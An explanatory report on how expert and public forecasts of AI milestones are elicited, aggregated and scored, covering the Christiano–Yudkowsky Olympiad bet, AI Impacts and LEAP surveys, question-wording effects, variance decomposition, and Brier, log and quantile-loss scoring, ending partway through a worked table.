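# How well expert forecasts of AI capabilities hold up, and how expert confidence is measured

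## What is a forecast of an AI milestone, and who makes them?

People who build or study artificial intelligence regularly forecast what it will be able to do next, giving dates and probabilities. Researchers collect these forecasts through surveys and tournaments, betting websites accept them from anyone, and the heads of AI companies offer them in interviews. People rely on them when making laws, investments and career choices, because most can't wait to see what happens. For a long time few forecasts could be checked, but by late 2026 enough deadlines have passed to examine which ones came true and who made them.

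In this report, a milestone is a stated task that an AI system might perform, with a test for deciding whether it has done so. A forecast gives the probability that an AI system will reach the milestone by a given date.

### The parts of a usable forecast

People argued for years over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Each country sends six contestants to work on six very hard problems, and about 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

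In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on the dangers of AI, disagreed publicly about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), published the following February, turned their disagreement into a forecast that a third party could check. The milestone was a gold-medal score under the contest's time limits, and the deadline was the 2025 Olympiad. The AI had to exist before the contest it entered. Christiano gave a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The forecast also needed a resolution rule, meaning criteria fixed in advance for deciding what had happened.

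Both men thought an AI gold unlikely, but one thought it twice as likely as the other, a difference we can see only because they gave probabilities.

Choosing the milestone was harder. Christiano mainly believed that machines would struggle with the hardest Olympiad problems, and a gold medal is a noisy test of that. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, and the easier ones can be close to mechanical. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that in a year like 2015, a program built for certain types of problem might score 35 points by fully solving five problems, yet have no chance of solving the sixth. So Christiano added a separate, lower forecast for "the single hardest problem", which he defined as problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of subjects. Other commenters soon found flaws in this procedure. A milestone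 stands in for an ability that people care about, and an AI can reach the milestone without having that ability.

Manifold, a website where people trade on the outcomes of questions, mostly with play money, opened a market on the disagreement, titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In July 2024 the market's deadline had to be reworded from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", because the first version could mean either the start or the end of the year.

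Most of the trouble, though, came from the resolution rule. Yudkowsky's forecast started from the *IMO Grand Challenge*, a proposed contest for AI systems with strict conditions. The AI would get 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, as humans do, and no internet access. Its proofs had to pass Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its makers also had to release it as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky objected to this last condition because a company could have the capability without publishing the code, so he restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability existed.

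Other people wrote other rules for what looks like the same question:

- The Manifold market on the disagreement would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders complained that the two had described the task differently.
- Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered the 2025 contest alone. It accepted proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and required a reliable published report within a month, a limit meant partly to keep the solutions from slipping into an AI's training data.
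- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), on a site that pools forecasts without any trading, kept the open-source condition.
- *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a private wager that borrowed Metaculus's conditions, dropped the open-source one and named a referee in case the two sides could not agree.

Because of these differences, two forecasts of "AI wins Olympiad gold" may be forecasts of different events. When OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, Christiano confirmed that the bet's milestone had been reached, but a member of the Lean community wrote in its *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that nobody was claiming to have met the Grand Challenge's conditions. The Metaculus question was still open that October. Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that a model with openly downloadable weights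 matched the score only in November.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". The Forecasting Research Institute, the research group behind that panel, has collected statements by the heads of AI companies. In one from August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected "something that we could sort of reasonably call AGI" (artificial general intelligence), maybe in five to ten years. He added that it would have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, but this still leaves room for dispute. If a system in 2033 could do most office work but couldn't learn a new board game as quickly as a child, Hassabis could reasonably say his forecast was right and a critic could reasonably say it was wrong. "Maybe" is also imprecise, since it fits a 30% chance about as well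 as a 70% one.

Some forecasts are vaguer than others. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. His forecast has a firm date but no test for whether it came true. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That forecast has a rough deadline and can be checked against government unemployment figures. But Amodei said only that this "could" happen and gave no probability, so the forecast would not be refuted if unemployment stayed at 4%.

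### Benchmark scores, jobs and effects on the world

Milestones also differ in what they measure. People forecast some kinds much better than others, so it helps to distinguish them.

Benchmark scores are the easiest milestones to forecast in a checkable way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI systems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes several that come up often. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved. RE-Bench, made by the research organisation METR, instead scores how much an AI improves the working code supplied with each of seven open-ended machine learning problems. METR sets the starting code's performance at 0 and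 a human expert's solution at 1, then averages over the problems. A score of 1.2 means that the AI's improvements were, on average, a fifth larger than the experts'.

Benchmarks suit forecasters because their scores are published and there are usually past scores to extrapolate from. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores bunch up near the top and stop registering progress. Test questions also leak into training data, so a model may have seen the answers. The Olympiad works much like a small benchmark, with the great advantage that its problems are new every July.

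METR also produces a measure that, at least in principle, has no fixed ceiling of 100%. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means how long the task takes a human expert, not the AI. METR times people on a collection of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the institute began a survey in April 2026. This means the best model could finish tasks that take an expert an hour and a half about four times in five. A model's 50% horizon is always longer than its 80% horizon, so a forecast must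 state the percentage to define its milestone fully.

A second kind of milestone is a real-world ability, above all the ability to do a job. An accountant's competence can't be scored against an answer key, so forecasters have tried to define these milestones very carefully. In the same 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody is going to test every occupation, so the question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. Another milestone of this kind is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that can take over a remote employee's job with no more setup than a new hire needs.

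Other forecasts concern AI's effects on the world, such as revenue, employment or hours of work. These are measured with statistics, which can be misunderstood or uncertain. One question asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their current rate of income scaled up to a year. Epoch AI considered whether some respondents had instead estimated the money earned during the calendar year. Another question asked what share of US work hours generative AI assists, and gave forecasters a starting value of 2%. Murphy and colleagues report that a later version of the same study put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%. Uncertainty about the current value makes a forecast for 2030 more uncertain, even before considering how AI will develop.

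An AI can pass a test long before any company uses it, and companies can use it long before employment figures change. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to people having different targets in mind, but add that plenty of disagreement remains even when people use the same definition.

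### Who makes the forecasts

The AI Impacts surveys, which began with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and had further rounds in 2022 and 2023, ask researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI will reach a long list of milestones. These respondents are domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject and not for a forecasting record. The 2017 team noted that experts in politics had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation at predicting political events. They hoped AI experts would do better because progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and because averaging many people's answers removes some of the individual error.

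Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting record rather than for expertise in AI. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams forecast the answers to hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics and mostly less than a year ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one of those years, and the rest by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They showed measurable skill on questions such as "will there be a violent incident in the South China Sea", but it is not obvious that this skill carries over to predicting AI benchmark scores.

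In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One question was what year an AI would win Olympiad gold. Many of the domain experts knew about pandemics or nuclear weapons but had no special knowledge of AI.

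In June 2025, the same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public about AI. Its organisers sought prominent experts of the kind policymakers would consult. They defined "expert" more broadly than AI Impacts did, and included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

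Lab insiders are the executives and employees of companies that build frontier AI models. Some employees forecast as members of expert panels. LEAP's industry members, for example, include 20 people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, though Nvidia is better known for chips than for models. No one selects the executives who make forecasts. Their forecasts get attention because of their positions, and they choose when to speak and how precisely. They may know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not, but they also have products to sell and investors to impress.

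Forecasting platforms such as Manifold and Metaculus are open to anyone. So is AI Digest's yearly online survey, which asks people to forecast where benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion will stand at the end of the year. The first round, the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, drew 421 respondents, mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. They were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Epoch AI found that nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

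Few, if any, of these forecasts come from average citizens. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who were unusually active in earlier studies, and the organisers weight their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for things like age or education, but not for how much the participants enjoy filling in forecasting surveys.

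## How do researchers get experts to state their confidence?

The simplest method is to ask for one probability that something will happen. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved when the experts answered in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

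When a question is about a quantity, such as the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, the panel asks for quantiles instead of a single probability. Quantiles are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. If your 25th percentile is 9%, you think there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below 9%. Panelists usually give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. For work hours in 2030, the median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%, though the three may have come from different people.

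Researchers can ask about dates by fixing the year and asking for a probability ("what is the chance by 2030?"), or by fixing the probability and asking for a year ("by when is there a 50% chance?"). AI Impacts used both formats in its 2023 survey, giving each to a random half of respondents.

Neither format works very well if the event might never happen. In its April 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore split its AGI question in two. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then said when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median answers were 80% for the first question and, for the second, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who gave all these answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at only 80% × 50% = 40%, and would reach even odds some time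 between 2050 and 2065.

### How much the wording matters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the two date formats give different results, though they should agree. If you think there's a 50% chance of something within 20 years, you should answer "20 years" to one question and "50%" to the other. One question in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the chance at 50% after 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at 50% after 34. The same thing happened in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team weights them equally and arrives at a 50% chance by 2047.

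A different change of wording made an even bigger difference. Another group of respondents forecast when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. This is strange, because an occupation seems to be either a bundle of tasks or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys.

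Could the gap come from the statistics? Both dates come from fitted and averaged curves, which can do odd things. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the answers from before any fitting, and the gap is already there:

| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
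| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those asked about occupations may have been allowing for wars and other disasters. On average, respondents gave full automation within 20 years a 35% chance when asked about tasks and a 12% chance when asked about occupations. For disruption alone to explain the difference, they would have to see about a 65% chance of a disaster bad enough to prevent full automation in that time. It's hard to believe that the average researcher is that pessimistic, though a few may be.

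The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents made forecasts for four: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category of answer was computing and mathematics, so many respondents may have been thinking of jobs like their own. Automating every occupation sounds much more demanding once you have a difficult example in mind. Everyone in the occupations group answered the questions in this order, so we can't tell from the survey how much it mattered.

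People may also have understood the questions differently. While testing the questions, Grace and colleagues got the impression that some people might include physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Others might have forecast when employers would replace people, even though both questions said to ignore adoption. These seem like natural mistakes, but the team has not measured how common they were.

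Another result supports the earlier date. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate forward gives a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for tasks than to the 93 they gave for occupations. But this calculation assumes a constant rate of progress and applies to one research area at a time, so it shows only that the task forecasts fit better with what researchers say about their own work. The team says it does not know what causes the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. I tentatively think, on this evidence, that question order and differing interpretations explain more of it than fear of disruption does.

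Most people hear about only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the result for tasks, and one gave both. Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This stops people from choosing the date they like, but the 2073 figure is a compromise between two sets of answers that differ widely. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable".

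### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave only three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. To get a date like 2047, AI Impacts had to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

Suppose a respondent gives the median answers in the table: a 10% chance of machines doing every task within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These are three points on a curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. AI Impacts assumes that the curve belongs to the gamma family, a set of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale. A computer adjusts these numbers to make the squared gaps between the curve and the three points as small as possible. For this respondent, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years fit well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the three points. The curve also gives a chance of about 24%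 within ten years, a period for which the respondent gave no estimate.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two of the points exactly, but usually not all three. Some of the fits are very poor. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and received a curve that gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Squared error allows this because it penalizes the difference between 90% and 99.98% no more than the difference between 50% and 60%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and also tried a different measure of error. Neither change made much difference to the combined result, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

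The method of combining the curves matters much more. For each future year, AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities. One could instead take the median. If three people give 5%, 10% and 90% for some year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. A confident minority can shift the mean without changing the median.

With real respondents, the mean is higher than the median in the early years, because a few people expect automation soon. Later the median overtakes it, because a few people expect automation to take centuries or never to happen. For occupations in the years 2080 and 2100, many respondents are near 0%, many are near 100%, and few are in between. The averaged curve for occupations therefore climbs so slowly that it doesn't reach 80% until 2843, a date that mostly reflects the views of people who expect automation very late or never. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very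 low" confidence that it is an improvement.

Averaging the years themselves would not give a useful figure, because some people entered enormous numbers. Among respondents asked for a 50% date for all occupations, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide combined curve can mean two different things. Every expert might be unsure, or every expert might be sure of something different. The law of total variance separates the two. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and if you pool the experts' distributions with equal weight, then:

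total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Two hypothetical experts, Ana and Ben, forecast the percentage of work hours in which people will use AI. Ana thinks it will be either 10 or 20, with equal probability. Her mean is 15, and both possibilities are 5 away from it, so her variance is 5² = 25. Ben thinks it will be either 20 or 40, also with equal probability. His mean is 30 and his variance is 10² = 100. The average of the two variances, 62.5, comes from the experts' own uncertainty. Their means of 15 and 30 are each 7.5 away from the overall mean of 22.5, so disagreement contributes 7.5² = 56.25. The total variance is 118.75, with 53% from uncertainty and 47% from disagreement. Pooling the four possibilities (10, 20, 20 and 40) and calculating their variance directly gives the same total.

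Murphy and colleagues did the same with the panel's answers. For work hours in 2030, the split happened to match the example, 53% to 47%. Across all the questions with quantiles, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement for 51%. For work hours, the total standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose from 5.7 percentage points in the 2025 forecasts to 22 in the 2030 forecasts, and disagreement made up a larger share of the variance in the 2030 forecasts.

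The 49% and 51% are approximate. Panelists gave no estimates below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the researchers used fitted curves to estimate the extremes, which strongly affect variance. The two are also similar in a cruder comparison that needs no fitting. The middle half of experts gave best guesses for work hours between 9% and 30%, while the typical expert's own range, from 25th to 75th percentile, was 9% to 28%.

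Half of the total uncertainty is a large share to come from disagreement among experts. In *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, each forecaster's own uncertainty makes up about nine-tenths of the total when inflation is at its target. Those forecasters mostly agree on what is likely and are unsure in similar ways, so it doesn't matter much which of them you ask. It matters a great deal with AI, and much of the spread would disappear if we knew whose forecasts to trust.

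AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree with each other. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". But among other respondents to the survey, 15% put the chance of this happening within 20 years at 4% or less, and another 15% put it at 75% or more.

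Some researchers try to reduce disagreement instead of measuring it. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Sarma and colleagues mention a review of 13 such studies about the future of AI, published between 2014 and 2024. The method can help people who have missed an important argument. But experts may also move towards the group because they are uncomfortable disagreeing with it, and the narrower range then makes the group look better informed than it is.

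### Predicting what a later panel will say

Some of the most interesting questions have no official statistic that could settle them. No government agency is going to announce that AI progress has been "rapid". Researchers can still get an answer by asking a panel to judge when the time comes, and having today's forecasters predict the verdict. This is intersubjective resolution in a broad sense. (Murphy and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for methods that reward forecasters by comparing their answers with one another's.)

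In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first survey, panelists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match for reality. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and it can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

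The paper that Murphy and colleagues released in November 2025 reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, but a share of votes is not a probability. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will mistakenly call it rapid. This expert should answer 23%, despite giving rapid progress no chance at all. Another expert might see a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best answer is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. You can't tell from either answer alone how likely the expert thinks rapid progress is.

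Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the paper, publicly pointed out the problem. A blogger who writes as titotal worked through the mathematics and raised it with the institute, which accepted the criticism. By early December it had changed the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard had also complained that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress, and that there was no option for less. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, but agreed that the phrase should appear whenever they report the result.

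The corrected sentence describes the question accurately, but we still don't know which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios run to several pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The researchers described it wrongly in their own paper, so a busy panelist could easily have made the same mistake. I would treat the 23% as a rough sign that experts lean away from the rapid scenario, and wouldn't use it in a calculation.

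The institute had a sensible reason to ask this way. It wants to score the answers in 2030, and nobody can score a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. The AGI question from 2026 is better because panelists gave the probability of a majority verdict, so their answers really are probabilities. But those answers still combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about how the panel will judge it. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks experts will argue about it for another decade should answer 2050.

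### Who answers, and how carefully

Because the experts disagree so much, the results depend on who takes part. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Grace and colleagues compared the people who responded with those who didn't, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could check, but people with strong views about the future of AI may still have been more likely to respond.

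The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel recruited more selectively. Its organisers looked for highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, people who had worked on leading models, staff at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined. They asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Of the about 4,000 people on the organisers' lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rest of the 339 experts came through other routes, including the recommendations.

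Few of the invited experts accepted, so those who responded may differ from the rest. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI labs were under-represented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups and less to the others, their main results hardly changed. This is good evidence that the imbalance in these groups isn't driving the results. But it assumes that the lab employees who responded think like those who declined, and employees who know the most about unreleased models may be the least free to discuss them.

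Experts who agree to take part may not think hard about their forecasts, so some researchers offer incentives. The panel pays experts $2,000 a year for monthly surveys, or about $167 per survey, and pays superforecasters half as much. It also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules designed so that people do best by reporting what they really believe. AI Impacts has paid people only for taking part, if at all. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which such rules produced more accurate forecasts than no incentive did. However, they note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage people to exaggerate, since an extreme forecast is more likely to come first. Accuracy prizes also give people little motivation when the outcome is many years away, as with a forecast made in 2025 about 2040.

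The time people spend suggests some effort. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, which had five or six forecasting questions. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, despite being paid less. The organisers removed only two experts for rushing through with almost no explanation. But careful people can still misunderstand a question. The organisers had to discard one about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

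Panelists also see background information, including recent values of whatever they are forecasting. This saves them from looking up the current figure, but it may keep their forecasts too close to it. Sarma and colleagues list this effect, called anchoring, among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

The units people answer in also affect their estimates, especially for unlikely events. A survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people had to give a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. People who think an event is very unlikely may choose a small, familiar percentage.

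Round numbers are also common in the AI Impacts data. Nearly all the typical answers Adamczewski lists are figures like 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Someone who says "50 years" probably doesn't mean to rule out 47, so the precision of a date like 2047 comes from the averaging. The most troublesome round number is zero. The median respondent gave a 0% chance that machines could do every occupation within ten years. Taken literally, a 0% answer means that no evidence could change the respondent's mind, though most who gave it presumably meant "very unlikely". It also rules out some methods of pooling forecasts, such as averaging the odds by multiplying them together, because a single 0% makes the whole group's forecast zero.

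## How is stated confidence scored once the outcome is known?

The simplest way to judge forecasters is to count how often they were right. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, includes about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its writers grade them a year later and publish a reason for each verdict. They have graded 69 predictions since 2018 and count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

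The writers gave no probabilities, so this record doesn't show how confident they were. They judged their own knowledge well if they thought each prediction was a little more likely than not, but they were badly overconfident if they were 95% sure of each one.

A hit rate also depends on which predictions people choose to make. The State of AI Report correctly predicted that challengers would fail to dent Nvidia's market position, which required only that things stay as they were. It also predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within the year, which counted as a miss but came true soon afterward. The writers point out that they could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. The report's hit rate also depends on how partial hits are scored. It is 48% if they count for nothing, 57% if they count as half, and 67% if they count in full.

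### Scoring a probability

When forecasters state probabilities, we can score each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If one person had given each of the 56 State of AI predictions with a clear verdict a 60% chance, they would have scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 on every hit and 0.6² = 0.36 on every miss, for an average of 0.24. Someone who had given each prediction a 95% chance would have scored almost 0 on the hits but 0.90 on the misses. Their average would have been 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%.

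The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better, though some sites, including Metaculus, reverse the sign. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, someone who said 50% scores 0.69, and someone who was certain and wrong scores infinity.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of awarding people the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so that a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 points if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 points on average, but 5% earns 0.80 and 0% earns 0.83, so the rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

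The Brier score removes this temptation. Suppose you believe that an event has probability q, but you state p. You expect to score (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. Your expected score is therefore:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If you believe an event has probability q and state p, your expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term depends only on your belief, so you can't change it by misreporting. The first term is zero if you state your real belief and positive otherwise. For example, if you believe 30%, you expect a score of 0.21 if you say 30% and 0.25 if you say 10%. The expected log score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest when p = q.

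### Forecasts of unlikely events

Although both rules reward honesty, they can judge the same forecasts very differently. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems did reach gold, so both groups score badly:

| | Forecast of 2.3% | Forecast of 8.6% |
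|---|---|---|
| Brier score, since AI reached gold | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Log score, since AI reached gold | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier score if AI had failed | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Log score if AI had failed | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The Brier score depends on how far each forecast was from 100%, and 2.3% and 8.6% are both far from it. The worst possible score is 1, so a forecast of one in a million would have scored only slightly worse than 2.3%. The difference between two log scores depends on the ratio of the forecasts. The experts gave the event 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so their log scores differ by ln 3.7, or about 1.3. The log scores for forecasts of 23% and 86% would differ by the same amount.

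For rare events, the ratio between two probabilities usually matters more than the difference. If you are deciding how much to spend preparing for a disaster, whether its chance is 1% or 0.1% matters far more than whether it is 50% or 49.1%. Both gaps are 0.9 percentage points, so mistaking one figure for the other adds the same amount, 0.00008, to your expected Brier score in each case. Under the log score, the expected penalty for stating 0.1% when the true chance is 1% is nearly 90 times the penalty for stating 49.1% when it is 50%. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the general result that the Brier penalty for a small error is the same whatever the true probability, while the log penalty grows steeply near 0% and 100%.

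The Brier score can favor a forecaster who is moderately good at uncertain events over one who predicts rare events perfectly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% for all the others, and gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good at the others, which cuts the score on those from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10, despite missing every rare event.

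The log score is therefore the better choice for unlikely milestones, but a single 0% forecast of something that then happens makes a person's average infinitely bad. This matters in practice because 0% was the typical answer when AI researchers forecast the automation of all occupations within ten years. Capping the penalty, for instance at the level for a 0.1% forecast, avoids infinite scores, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that the rule is then no longer proper. Someone who believes the chance is 0.1% would do better to say 0%, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and slightly smaller if it doesn't. Metaculus instead restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

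*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. This seems wise, because a forecaster who does well on only one may be benefiting from the choice of rule.

### Scoring a numerical forecast

When people forecast a quantity by giving quantiles, researchers can score each quantile with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For a quantile at level τ (0.25 for a 25th percentile), it is:

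- τ × (outcome − forecast), if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − τ) × (forecast − outcome), if the outcome is below it

This rewards honesty. If you raise your 25th percentile by one point, your penalty grows by 0.75 when the outcome is below it and shrinks by 0.25 when the outcome is above it. These changes balance on average when the outcome has a one-in-four chance of being below your estimate, which is what a 25th percentile means.

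In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and Epoch AI puts the actual figure at 80.9%. For that median, the loss is 0.5 × 7.1 = 3.55. Now imagine three people who all gave 88% as their 50th percentile but who differed in how sure they were:

| Hypothetical forecaster | 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
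| Moderately sure | 80, 88, 93 | 0.23, 3.55, 3.03 | 2.27 |
| Very sure | 86, 88, 90 | 3.83, 3.55, 2.28 | 3.22 |
| Very unsure | 50, 88, 100 | 7.73, 3.55, 4.78 | 5.35 |

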